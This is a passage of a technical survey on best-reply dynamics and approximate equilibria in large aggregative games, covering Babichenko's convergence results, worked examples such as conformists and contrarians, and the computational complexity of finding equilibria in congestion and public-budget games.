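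- Its limit frequency of approximate equilibria is at least 1 − e^(−c′n), for some positive constant c′. The limit frequency is the share of steps, over an infinitely long run, at which the players are at an approximate equilibrium.

The dynamic is random, so the first property holds with high probability, according to *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games* (2016).

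Babichenko's second paper, *Fast convergence of best-reply dynamics in aggregative games* (2018), extends both properties to aggregative games. An earlier version, *Best-Reply Dynamic in Large Aggregative Games*, dates from January 2013. Players now choose any number from 0 to 1, and payoffs are Lipschitz in the aggregate. In *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*, Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025) state the theorem as follows: for every ε > 0, there is a best-reply dynamic that reaches a profile with regret of order λε in a number of steps of order n·log n/ε². The dynamic therefore depends on the chosen ε, and halving ε quadruples the bound on the number of steps.

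Players move one at a time. Cummings and colleagues note that Babichenko uses "best react" for what they call an aggregative best response, so each player replies to the current average and ignores their own effect on it. The theorems hold without quasi-concave payoffs or monotone replies, so some players' replies can rise with the average while others' fall.

Becker and colleagues apply the second theorem to citizens dividing a public budget. Each of n citizens controls 1/n of the money and cares only about how the whole budget is divided. A citizen who wants an even split between two projects will put her whole share into the second if most of the others back the first. With two projects, a citizen's strategy is a single number, the amount she gives to the first, so Babichenko's theorem applies. As far as Becker and colleagues know, it is still open whether an exact equilibrium of the general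 two-project game can be computed in polynomial time.

### A thousand players taking random turns

For example, in the game of 500 conformists and 501 contrarians, one of the 1,001 players is picked uniformly at random at each turn and switches to whichever of 0 and 1 does better against the current average. Play never settles, because the game has no Wardrop equilibrium.

Suppose everyone starts at 0. While fewer than half the players choose 1, contrarians who get a turn switch to 1 and conformists stay at 0. After 1,000 turns, about 317 players choose 1, and a contrarian who is still at 0 could gain about 0.18 by switching. After 2,300 turns, about 450 players choose 1 and the largest regret is about 0.05.

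The number choosing 1 passes half only when the last contrarian gets a turn, which takes about 6,800 turns on average. At that moment all 501 contrarians choose 1 and all 500 conformists choose 0, so every player would gain by switching, but by at most 0.0015.

From then on, the players keep changing sides. If everyone replied to the current average, 500 players would choose 1 when the average is above half, and 501 when it is below. Either way, the number choosing 1 moves towards half the players in expectation at each turn, by at least d/1001 if it is d away from half.

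This pull lowers the squared distance d² by at least 2d²/1001 per turn on average, while the randomness in who gets the turn raises it by at most 1. These effects must cancel in the long run, so d² averages at most about 500, and d is typically no more than about 22. The largest regret is therefore usually about 0.02 or less, although individual players never stop switching.

### Why the average settles

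A similar pull exists in any game where payoffs depend on the average of numbers between 0 and 1. Let B(a) be the average of all the players' best choices against a. Each player has a 1/n chance of getting the turn, and moves the average by 1/n of the change in their own strategy, so the expected change in the average is

(B(a) − a)/n.

The average tends to rise when B(a) > a and fall when B(a) < a. With many players, the randomness largely cancels out, and the average nearly follows the differential equation a′ = B(a) − a, where one unit of time is n turns. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) derives an equation of this type for a wider class of games, in which players revise their choices independently at random moments, and finds that the equation's approximation of a finite population becomes arbitrarily accurate as the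 population grows.

The proof below reconstructs how this drift leads to an approximate equilibrium, and Babichenko's own proof may differ. *Fast Convergence of Best-Reply Dynamics in Aggregative Games* cites work on sampling without replacement and on ballot problems, which concern the probability that one candidate stays ahead throughout a count. Both would be natural tools for studying an average that rises and falls with random turns.

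We divide the range of the average, 0 to 1, into intervals of width ε, as Kearns and Mansour did. At each turn, a random player finds the interval that contains the current average and switches to a best reply to its midpoint m, even if their old strategy is nearly as good. While the average stays in one interval, every player who gets a turn replies to the same m, so the average drifts towards a fixed target B(m).

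Almost every crossing of an interval is in the same direction. Suppose the target B(m) is at or above the midpoint. To leave through the bottom, the average must fall through the lowest quarter of the interval, a distance of ε/4. In that quarter, each turn raises the average by at least ε/(4n) in expectation and moves it by at most 1/n. By a standard bound on random walks, the probability of getting through is at most e^(−ε²n/8) per attempt. With 100,000 players and ε = 0.05, this is about 3 in 100 trillion. If the target is below the midpoint, the average is just as unlikely to leave through the top after entering from below.

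On a line, the average can't cross an interval upwards twice without crossing it downwards in between. So, apart from these very rare events, it crosses each interval completely at most once. We divide time into blocks of 2n·ln n turns. If the average visits three or more intervals during a block, it completely crosses at least one of them. There are 1/ε intervals, so this can happen in at most 1/ε blocks. Therefore, in at least one of the first 1/ε + 1 blocks, the average stays within two neighbouring intervals.

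In a block of this length, every player gets at least one turn with probability at least 1 − 1/n. At the end of the block in which the average stayed within two neighbouring intervals, each player's strategy is therefore a best choice against one of two midpoints, and the current average is at most 3ε/2 from either. Being wrong about the average by 3ε/2 costs a player at most 2λ × 3ε/2, and ignoring their own effect costs at most λ/n. No regret exceeds

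3λε + λ/n.

The players reach this profile within about (1/ε + 1) × 2n·ln n turns. This bound grows with n at the same rate as the one in Babichenko's theorem. It grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but the reconstruction works only if n is much larger than 1/ε², because otherwise crossings in the wrong direction are not rare.

No step of the argument requires comparing a player's replies to different averages, so monotonicity isn't needed. When replies jump at the boundary between two intervals, the average may stay near that boundary, as it does around 1/2 in the game of conformists and contrarians. Some players then play best replies to one interval's midpoint and some to the other's, but each of these replies is nearly best against both midpoints, because payoffs change little between neighbouring midpoints.

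The same argument shows that the long-run share of time the players spend away from an approximate equilibrium shrinks exponentially as n grows. Between two wrong-way crossings, the average makes at most 1/ε complete crossings, and each disturbs the players for a number of turns polynomial in n. The wait for a wrong-way crossing, however, grows exponentially with n. The probability that any player has gone more than n² turns without revising is also exponentially small in n.

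In the game of conformists and contrarians with 1,001 players, regret exceeds 0.1 only if the number of players choosing 1 is at least about 100 away from half, which is more than four times the typical distance. With 10,001 players, the number must be about 1,000 away from half, which is 14 times the typical distance.

### Waiting for the last player

Babichenko's second paper also proves that the quasi-linear bound, n times a logarithmic factor, is tight. For example, suppose players take turns at random, everyone starts at 0, and each player earns 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0, whatever the others do. A player who hasn't had a turn has a regret of 1, so the players reach an approximate equilibrium only when everyone has had a turn, which takes about n·log n turns on average.

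Probability textbooks call this the coupon collector's problem. When k players are still waiting, the next turn goes to one of them with probability k/n, so it takes n/k turns on average to reach another of them. Adding this up for every k from n down to 1 gives

n·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which is about n·(ln n + 0.58). For 1,000 players, it comes to about 7,485 turns. The first 990 players need about 4,556 of these turns, and the last ten need the other 2,929. If an approximate equilibrium allowed 1% of the players to have large regrets, the logarithmic factor would disappear.

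The time until every player has revised is short when measured in days, because more players revise each day in a larger population. If each player revises about once a day at a random moment, everyone has revised after about a week with 1,000 players and about two weeks with a million.

The players could avoid the logarithm by taking turns in a fixed order, since everyone would then have a turn within n steps. But a fixed order can keep them away from equilibrium. Suppose the 500 conformists always go first, followed by the 501 contrarians, and everyone starts at 0:

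- In the first round, the conformists stay at 0 and all the contrarians switch to 1, so 501 players choose 1.
- In the second round, the conformists see a majority and all switch to 1, which brings the number to 1,001. The contrarians then all switch to 0, which brings it down to 500.
- In the third round, the conformists see a minority and all switch to 0. Nobody now chooses 1, and the contrarians are about to switch again.

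The average keeps swinging between 0 and 1, and about 80% of the time some player could gain more than 0.1. Random turns prevent this by mixing the two groups, so their moves largely cancel.

Best-reply dynamics can also fail when all players move at once, as they did for the three Cournot firms. *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games* (2009) studies players who all look for a best reply at the same time. It proves that they learn successfully in games where sequences of approximate best replies converge, so it assumes the convergence that Babichenko proves for players who move one at a time.

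A coordinator can also find an approximate equilibrium by asking about payoffs. Goldberg and Turchetta (2014), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, count the individual payoffs an algorithm must look up. Their algorithm for two-strategy games with Lipschitz payoffs needs on the order of n·log n lookups, according to *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021). For the conformists and contrarians, it guarantees a regret of at most about 0.0015.

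Such a search can use bisection. The coordinator guesses how many players choose 1, asks everyone which strategy they would then prefer, and raises the guess if more players than that would choose 1. With 1,001 players, ten guesses are enough to find where the number who would choose 1 crosses the number guessed. This requires checking about 20,000 of the game's two million payoffs.

The logarithm here comes from the number of guesses, while in Babichenko's dynamic it comes from waiting for the last players to get a turn. Goldberg and Turchetta also prove that, for the general class of two-strategy anonymous games, even a randomised algorithm must look up on the order of n·log n payoffs to find a profile in which every player uses only nearly optimal strategies. This is a bound on payoff queries, not on the number of steps in a dynamic.

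### Reaching, staying and converging

A dynamic reaches an approximate equilibrium if the players are at one at some step, and it converges if their strategies settle down. The limit frequency measures an intermediate property, how often the players are at approximate equilibria in the long run. This can be nearly all the time even if they never settle on one.

Players can reach an approximate equilibrium and soon leave it. Suppose 1,000 players are all conformists, and exactly half of them choose 1. Nobody can gain more than 0.001 by switching, so this even split is an approximate equilibrium. The first player to get a turn is indifferent, but if that player switches from 0 to 1, everyone who gets a turn afterwards prefers 1. After about 700 turns, about 250 players are still at 0, and each could gain about 0.25 by switching. After about 6,800 turns, everyone has switched to 1, which is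 an exact equilibrium. The drift carries players away from the even split, and the dynamic stays only near averages that the drift pushes back towards.

Best-reply dynamics can reach an approximate equilibrium while still far from an exact one. Suppose a thousand Cournot firms, each able to produce up to 1/2, face a price of 1 − 3a, where a is their average output. They start from zero output and take turns in random order, each moving to its exact best reply, which accounts for its own effect on the price. The firms that get a turn produce 1/2 each until the price is close to zero. After about 1,100 turns, 665 firms produce 1/2, one produces about 0.42, and the other 334 produce nothing because they haven't yet had a turn. No firm could gain more than 0.0002 by changing its output, but in the exact equilibrium every firm produces about 1/3. Because the game has an exact potential, the outputs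 eventually converge to that equilibrium, but this takes many more turns and barely reduces what firms could gain by deviating.

The conformists and contrarians reach an approximate equilibrium and nearly always stay at one, but their strategies never converge. They would converge if each player kept their current strategy whenever changing it would gain them no more than 0.05. If everyone starts at 0, the contrarians then switch to 1 one by one until 450 have switched, which takes about 2,280 turns, and nobody moves again. Which 450 contrarians switch depends only on who gets a turn first.

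A process with this rule would stay at an approximate equilibrium once it reached one, so its limit frequency would be exactly 1. Babichenko's guarantee of slightly less than 1 suggests that the players in these dynamics keep revising even when they have almost nothing to gain.

In Dindoš and Mezzetti's two-player example, play keeps leaving the equilibrium because one player can shift the average by half its range. With a thousand players, each move shifts the average by at most a thousandth of its range, and a long series of moves in the wrong direction is very unlikely.

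### Why the aggregate must be a single number

The proof depends on the fact that an average moving along a line can return to its starting point only by retracing its path. An average with two coordinates can return by going round a loop instead.

Suppose many players each choose rock, paper or scissors. A player's payoff is the average result against everyone, with 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The aggregate is the share of players choosing each strategy, and two numbers describe it because the shares add up to 1. If a third of the players choose each strategy, everyone earns about −1/3 and nobody can gain much by switching, so the game has an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies.

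Suppose that 4/7 of the players choose rock, 1/7 paper and 2/7 scissors. Rock earns 2/7 − 2 × 1/7 = 0, paper earns 4/7 − 2 × 2/7 = 0, and scissors earns −1. If a few more players switch to paper, rock becomes worse than paper, and everyone who gets a turn chooses paper. After about 0.69n turns, half of the players who chose rock or scissors have switched, so the shares are 2/7 rock, 4/7 paper and 1/7 scissors. Paper and scissors now both earn 0, and scissors is about to become the best reply. Players then switch to scissors in the same way, and after that to rock. The shares return to their starting values after about 2.1n turns, and at every point of the loop some player could gain at least 1/2 by switching.

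With many players, play that starts even slightly away from equal shares also moves out to the loop. When everyone who gets a turn switches to the strategy that is currently best, the highest available payoff moves towards 0, the payoff from meeting only players who chose the same strategy. The highest payoff is −1/3 at equal shares and 0 everywhere on the loop. Lloyd Shapley described the first loop of this kind in 1964, in a two-player game.

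This is why Babichenko's first theorem is limited to two actions, where the number of players who choose one action determines the number who choose the other. The theorem for aggregative games likewise covers Becker and colleagues' citizens when they divide the budget between two projects, but not among three. Babichenko proved that adaptive dynamics can take exponentially many steps in n to reach an approximate equilibrium in games with two actions per player but no aggregate, according to *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games*.

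## Several aggregates, many-dimensional strategies and the cost of computing an equilibrium

When payoffs depend on several totals at once, most of the arguments for a single total fail. A list of totals does not allow the usual search for a point where a graph crosses the diagonal, and averages can cycle instead of converging. Kukushkin's game with vector sums has no equilibrium even though every best reply is decreasing. The difficulty arises when players' choices feed into different totals and payoffs depend on more than one of them. Many-dimensional strategies do not cause it by themselves, as long as everyone else's choices still reduce to one number for each player.

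### Choosing a market as well as an output

An equilibrium may exist even when strategy sets aren't convex. Harks and Klimm (2015), in *Equilibria in a class of aggregative location games*, study players who each choose one location and a quantity to supply there. Their strategy sets aren't convex because a player can't split supply between locations. Each location has its own total, and a player's payoff depends on their own quantity and the others' total at the chosen location.

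Suppose there are two markets, each with price 1 − X, and three Cournot firms that may supply only one market each. If all three supply the first market, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/16. A firm that moves to the empty market produces 1/2 and earns 1/4. The two firms left behind then raise their outputs to 1/3 and earn 1/9 each. The firms have now reached an equilibrium, because either of these two would earn at most 1/16 by following the firm that left, producing 1/4 against its 1/2.

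Harks and Klimm's proof follows the same steps. With every location held fixed, Kakutani's theorem gives quantities from which no player wants to deviate. If some player would gain by changing location, that player moves to a best reply, and the proof finds new quantities for the new locations. A list of totals falls in dictionary order with every such move, so the procedure must end. The proof needs four assumptions:

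- A player never gains when others supply more at the same location.
- A player's marginal payoff falls as their own quantity and the location's total rise.
- Payoffs are continuous.
- Each player cares only about quantities, and not about which of their permitted locations they are at.

If any one of these four conditions is dropped, some games have no equilibrium, although two-player games don't need the last one. The last condition is the most restrictive, since it rules out firms for which one market is cheaper to serve than another, except by a fixed amount.

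### What counts as hard

A procedure that ends after finitely many steps may still take longer than anyone can wait. Computer scientists therefore ask how the number of steps grows with the length of the game's description:

- An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input, up to a constant factor.
- A problem is NP-complete if it is among the hardest yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time.
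- A problem is PLS-complete if it is among the hardest problems of finding a local optimum, meaning a solution that no single permitted change improves, when each change is easy to check.
- A problem is PPAD-complete if it is among the hardest problems of finding another end of a path in a vast network, given one end and a quick way to find each point's neighbours.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these complete problems, and finding one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the same class. PPAD and PLS suit games that always have an equilibrium, where deciding whether one exists is trivial but finding one may not be.

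### One total is easy, approximately

With a single aggregate, an approximate equilibrium takes little computation. Kearns and Mansour find where the replies cross the diagonal using 8ρ/ε intervals, where ρ bounds the slope of the payoffs, and two payoffs per player in each interval. For the 1,001 conformists and contrarians, with ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this means 800 intervals and about 1.6 million payoffs, whereas a full table of the game would list 2^1001 profiles.

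Kearns and Mansour also describe how players can find an approximate equilibrium themselves when the summary is a weighted sum. Each player has two actions and a probability of choosing each. In every round, all players learn the expected value of the summary and shift their probabilities by a small fraction β towards the action that seems best given that value.

All players move at once here, but their steps are small, so they don't overshoot as the three Cournot firms did. Each round, the summary moves a fraction β of the way towards its target, a step smaller than the width of an interval. It rises while its target is above it and falls while its target is below, so if it returns to an interval it has left, it stays within that interval and one neighbour from then on. The number of rounds the players need to get close to an equilibrium depends on the desired accuracy but not on the number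 of players. However, they end up with mixed strategies, whose randomness adds an error of order ρ·log(n)/√n when each player's weight is of order 1/n.

### Several totals: searching a grid

Cummings and colleagues gave the first algorithm for games with several aggregates. Each player has m actions, and each of the d aggregates is a sum of the players' contributions. No player can shift any aggregate by more than γ, and a payoff changes by no more than the aggregate that changes most. Without the privacy protections that are the main subject of their paper, the algorithm works as follows:

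1. Lay a grid with spacing α over all possible values of the aggregates.
2. At each grid point, list the actions that are nearly best for each player if the aggregates have those values.
3. Use a linear program to look for mixtures of the listed actions whose expected aggregates are within α of the grid point.
4. When such mixtures exist, draw one action for each player from that player's mixture.

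The rock, paper and scissors game in which best replies cycle has two aggregates, the shares of rock and paper. At the grid point with half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, paper earns 0, rock −1/4 and scissors −3/4. If the tolerance is small, only paper is a near-best reply. Everyone would then choose paper, which doesn't match the grid point, so the algorithm moves to another one. Where each share is close to a third, all three actions are nearly equally good, and an equal mixture approximately reproduces the shares. The algorithm has then found an approximate equilibrium, which the players' own best replies never reach. If 900 players draw their actions from this mixture, the number choosing each action is typically about 14 away from 300.

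With probability at least 1 − β, where β is now a small failure probability, the resulting pure profile has a regret of at most

ζ + 4α + 2γ + 2E,

where ζ = γ·√(8n·log(2mn)) and E = γ·√((n/2)·ln((2d + 2)/β)).

The term ζ is Azrieli and Shmaya's bound, which guarantees that the linear program has a solution at some grid point. The term E is the error from drawing actions at random. If γ is 1/n, both terms shrink roughly like 1/√n, and α can be as small as computing time allows.

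Each linear program takes polynomial time, but the number of grid points is exponential in d. If every aggregate lies between 0 and 1 and α is 0.05, two aggregates give 441 grid points and ten give about 17 trillion. For any fixed number of aggregates, the running time is polynomial in the numbers of players and actions.

The linear program can also minimise a cost that is summed over players, and the profile it finds has a cost at most E above the minimum over pure ζ-equilibria. This helps a mediator who recommends actions and wants to steer players to a good equilibrium. The full algorithm adds noise so that one player's report hardly affects the recommendations to others, which leaves players with little to gain by lying. With γ = 1/n, the gain is at most of order √d/n^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

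Cummings and colleagues apply this to traders who can each buy one unit of each of d securities, sell one unit or stay out. A security's price rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the number of buyers minus the number of sellers goes from −λ/2 to λ/2. Here λ is a number of traders, not a Lipschitz constant. Traders may value combinations of securities in any way, so one might want two securities together but neither alone. A larger λ gives each trader less influence on prices, which improves the approximation. It also raises the most that the market maker, who trades with everyone at these prices, can lose on each security, which is λ/16.

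### Dividing a public budget

In the model of Becker and colleagues, citizens dividing a public budget choose from a continuum, so their actions cannot be listed. With two projects, let a be the share of the budget that the first project receives.

Suppose three citizens each control a third of the budget and want a to be as close as possible to their ideals of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. In equilibrium, the citizen whose ideal is 0.9 gives a full third to the first project, and the one whose ideal is 0.2 gives it nothing. The remaining citizen gives a sixth, which brings a to 0.5. The first citizen would like a to be higher and the second would like it to be lower, but both have already put all their money into the project they favor. Best replies fall as the others give more to the first project, so the potential built from best replies applies too.

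Other preferences can rule out an equilibrium. In an example from Becker and colleagues, one of two citizens maximises √a + √(1 − a) and so wants an even split, while the other maximises a² + (1 − a)² and wants the money concentrated. If a isn't 1/2, the first citizen can move it closer, and if it is, the second gains by moving it away.

The same conflict remains with 500 citizens of each kind, but the gain from switching can be very small. If those who want an even split all fund the second project and the others all fund the first, a is 1/2, and a citizen who prefers concentration could gain only 2/1000², or 0.000002, by switching.

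Babichenko's dynamics reach such an approximate equilibrium quickly. As far as Becker and colleagues knew when they published their paper in May 2026, no one had settled whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find an exact equilibrium in every two-project game that has one.

They do have exact polynomial-time algorithms for several common types of preference, with any number of projects:

- **Linear preferences.** A citizen's payoff is the sum of each project's funding times a fixed value. Citizens simply fund the projects that they value most, whatever the others do. A linear program can pick out the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.
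- **Leontief preferences.** A citizen needs projects in fixed proportions, and the payoff depends on whichever is shortest of money. All equilibria give the same overall budget, the one that maximises the product of the citizens' payoffs. If one citizen needs projects A and B equally and two others need only A, the product is B·A², so A receives 2/3 and B receives 1/3.
- **Approval preferences with diminishing or increasing returns.** Each citizen approves some projects and adds up a payoff from each, using the same function for all of them. If every citizen's function is strictly concave, the equilibria are the same as for Leontief preferences, and linear programming finds one. If every function is strictly convex, a greedy rule works: the project with the most approvals gets all the money of the citizens who approve it, and the rule then repeats with those who are left.
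- **Distance from an ideal budget.** Each citizen wants to minimise the sum of the gaps between actual and ideal funding. The algorithm takes the projects one by one. For each, it goes through the citizens from the highest ideal to the lowest, and each tops up the project to their ideal level if they have enough money left.

In the last case, nobody ends up funding a project beyond their own ideal, because everyone who adds money later has a lower ideal and stops there. Everyone also spends their whole share. If a citizen had money left over, every project would have reached at least that citizen's ideal level. Those levels add up to the entire budget, so no money could be left.

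The algorithm for Leontief preferences solves a problem that Brandt and colleagues left open in 2023. It tests whether some budget gives the citizens' payoffs a geometric mean of at least z, and narrows down the largest possible z by bisection. The test is fast because the budgets that reach a given z form a convex set. The search ends at an exact answer because the equilibrium consists of fractions whose numerators and denominators have a limited number of digits.

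If citizens control unequal shares of the budget, the algorithms can split each citizen into clones with equal shares and add up what the clones spend. Shares of 3/10 and 7/10 need ten clones, but shares with large denominators can need an enormous number. It is not known whether a polynomial-time method exists for unequal shares, for instance with Leontief preferences.

### Exact sums of large numbers

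Exact equilibria can be hard to find even when there are few aggregates and each player has only two actions. Suppose several players each own a weight and choose whether to put it on a scale, earning nothing either way. Two other players, a pursuer and an evader, each choose 0 or 1. If the scale holds exactly half of the total weight, the pursuer and evader both earn nothing. Otherwise, the pursuer earns 1 if their choices match and the evader earns 1 if they differ.

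The game has a pure equilibrium only if the weights can be split into two groups with equal sums. Otherwise, either the pursuer or the evader can always gain by changing strategy. Weights of 3, 4, 5 and 6 can be split (3 + 6 = 4 + 5), but weights of 3, 5, 6 and 6 can't. Deciding whether a long list of large numbers can be split this way is a classic NP-complete problem.

The game has three aggregates (the weight on the scale and the two other choices) and two possible payoffs. Soundy and colleagues proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for games like this, where the aggregate is a sum of the players' contributions.

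The hardness depends on large numbers, and Soundy and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of values the aggregate can take. For each possible value, it lists the actions that would be best replies to it, as in the search through backward replies. It then adds the players one at a time, recording the partial sums they can reach, to check whether one listed action per player can produce the value. For 1,000 players with whole-number weights of up to 100, there are at most 100,001 possible totals. If the weights have a hundred digits, the list of totals is too long to compute.

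The hardness also depends on payoffs that jump when the scale passes exactly half. If payoffs were Lipschitz and each weight were a small part of the total, an approximate equilibrium would exist, and the grid search would find one.

### Long improvement paths

In a congestion game, improving moves always end at a pure equilibrium, but they can take exponentially many steps. Fabrikant and colleagues proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in general, so no other method is likely to be fast either.

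Here too, paths can be exponentially long only if the delays are exponentially large compared with the length of the game's description. Suppose 1,000 drivers use 100 roads and each delay is a whole number of minutes, at most 60. Rosenthal's sum is then at most 6 million, and every improving move lowers it by at least 1, so the drivers reach an equilibrium within 6 million moves.

The hardness result also depends on drivers having different sets of routes. Fabrikant and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for road networks where all drivers share the same start and destination. Becker and colleagues list other easy cases, including a constant-factor approximation for games whose delays are polynomials of bounded degree. Soundy and colleagues' algorithm is fast when the number of roads is fixed.

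### Players who weigh the totals differently

Large numbers aren't the main obstacle in the games behind the PPAD results. In *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, Klimm and Warode (2018) consider players, such as delivery companies, who each control a flow of traffic and can divide it among routes in any proportions. If a road carries total traffic X, player i's delay there is a·X + b, where a and b can depend on both the road and the player. Each player minimises the total delay of their own traffic.

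These costs are convex in the player's own strategy, so Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. How hard it is to compute depends on how the slope a differs between players. An extra unit of player j's traffic on a road raises player i's marginal cost there by player i's slope. If all players have the same slope on each road, these effects are equal, so the game passes the cross-derivative test and an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time by minimising a convex potential. If one player's slopes are the same multiple of another's on every road, rescaling that player's costs makes the effects equal, but no rescaling does so if the multiple varies from road to road.

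Klimm and Warode proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in this case, even with two players on a road map that can be drawn without crossings. Their method of finding one shows how the path in the definition of PPAD arises. It begins with no traffic, where the equilibrium is obvious, and scales up everyone's traffic in proportion. The equilibrium moves in a straight line until a player starts or stops using a road, at which point the line bends.

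Sometimes the method can continue only by reducing traffic for a while before increasing it again, and the path it follows may have exponentially many bends. When all players have the same costs on each road, the method never has to reduce traffic.

The difficulty arises only when the roads form a network and the slopes differ. If each player divides traffic among parallel roads, *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Singleton Congestion Games* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for an exact equilibrium, even when slopes differ. The algorithm first solves a version in which players can move traffic only in packets of a fixed size.

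Computing an equilibrium can be hard even when every driver is too small to affect traffic. Klimm and Warode also proved that finding such an equilibrium, called a Wardrop equilibrium, is PPAD-complete if several classes of drivers experience different delays on the same roads.

Computing an equilibrium can also be hard when each player has little influence and the equilibrium need only be approximate. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* starts from games with two actions per player in which even approximate mixed equilibria are PPAD-complete to find. It replaces each player with a population of L members, who respond to the average behaviour of each of the other populations. One member can change anyone else's payoff by at most 1/L, so a pure approximate equilibrium exists when the populations are large. The share of each population that chooses an action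 in that equilibrium gives the original player's probability of choosing it in an approximate mixed equilibrium. Finding the pure equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as finding the mixed one.

This result depends on having many averages, one for each population, that different players weigh differently. With (n/ε)^5 players and n averages, the number of averages grows only as the fifth root of the number of players. The game meets the assumptions of Cummings and colleagues' algorithm, so a version polynomial in the number of aggregates would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Its exponential dependence on d is therefore probably unavoidable for games in general.

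### Vector strategies without a potential

When players choose vectors from a continuum, algorithms can use strong monotonicity in place of a potential. Let F(x) list every player's marginal cost at profile x. F is strongly monotone if there is a constant κ > 0 such that, for any two profiles x and y, the inner product of F(x) − F(y) and x − y is at least κ times the squared distance between x and y. For the three Cournot firms without a licence fee, the inner product is the sum of the squared differences in output plus the square of the summed differences, so κ = 1. The condition can also hold when one player's replies rise and another's fall, because their effects on the inner product can cancel, but it excludes the licence fee because each player's cost must be convex in their own strategy. *Efficient algorithm for approximating Nash equilibrium of distributed aggregative games* (Xu, Chen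 and colleagues, 2021) uses strong monotonicity for players who can't observe the aggregate. Each player keeps an estimate of the aggregate, compares it with neighbours in a communication network, and adjusts their own strategy to lower their cost. To save computation, the algorithm replaces curved strategy sets with polyhedra that fit inside them. Strong monotonicity ensures that this simplified game has only one equilibrium and that the players approach it exponentially fast. That equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the original game. But for games with both vector strategies and several aggregates, Becker and colleagues could find no algorithm in the literature that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time.
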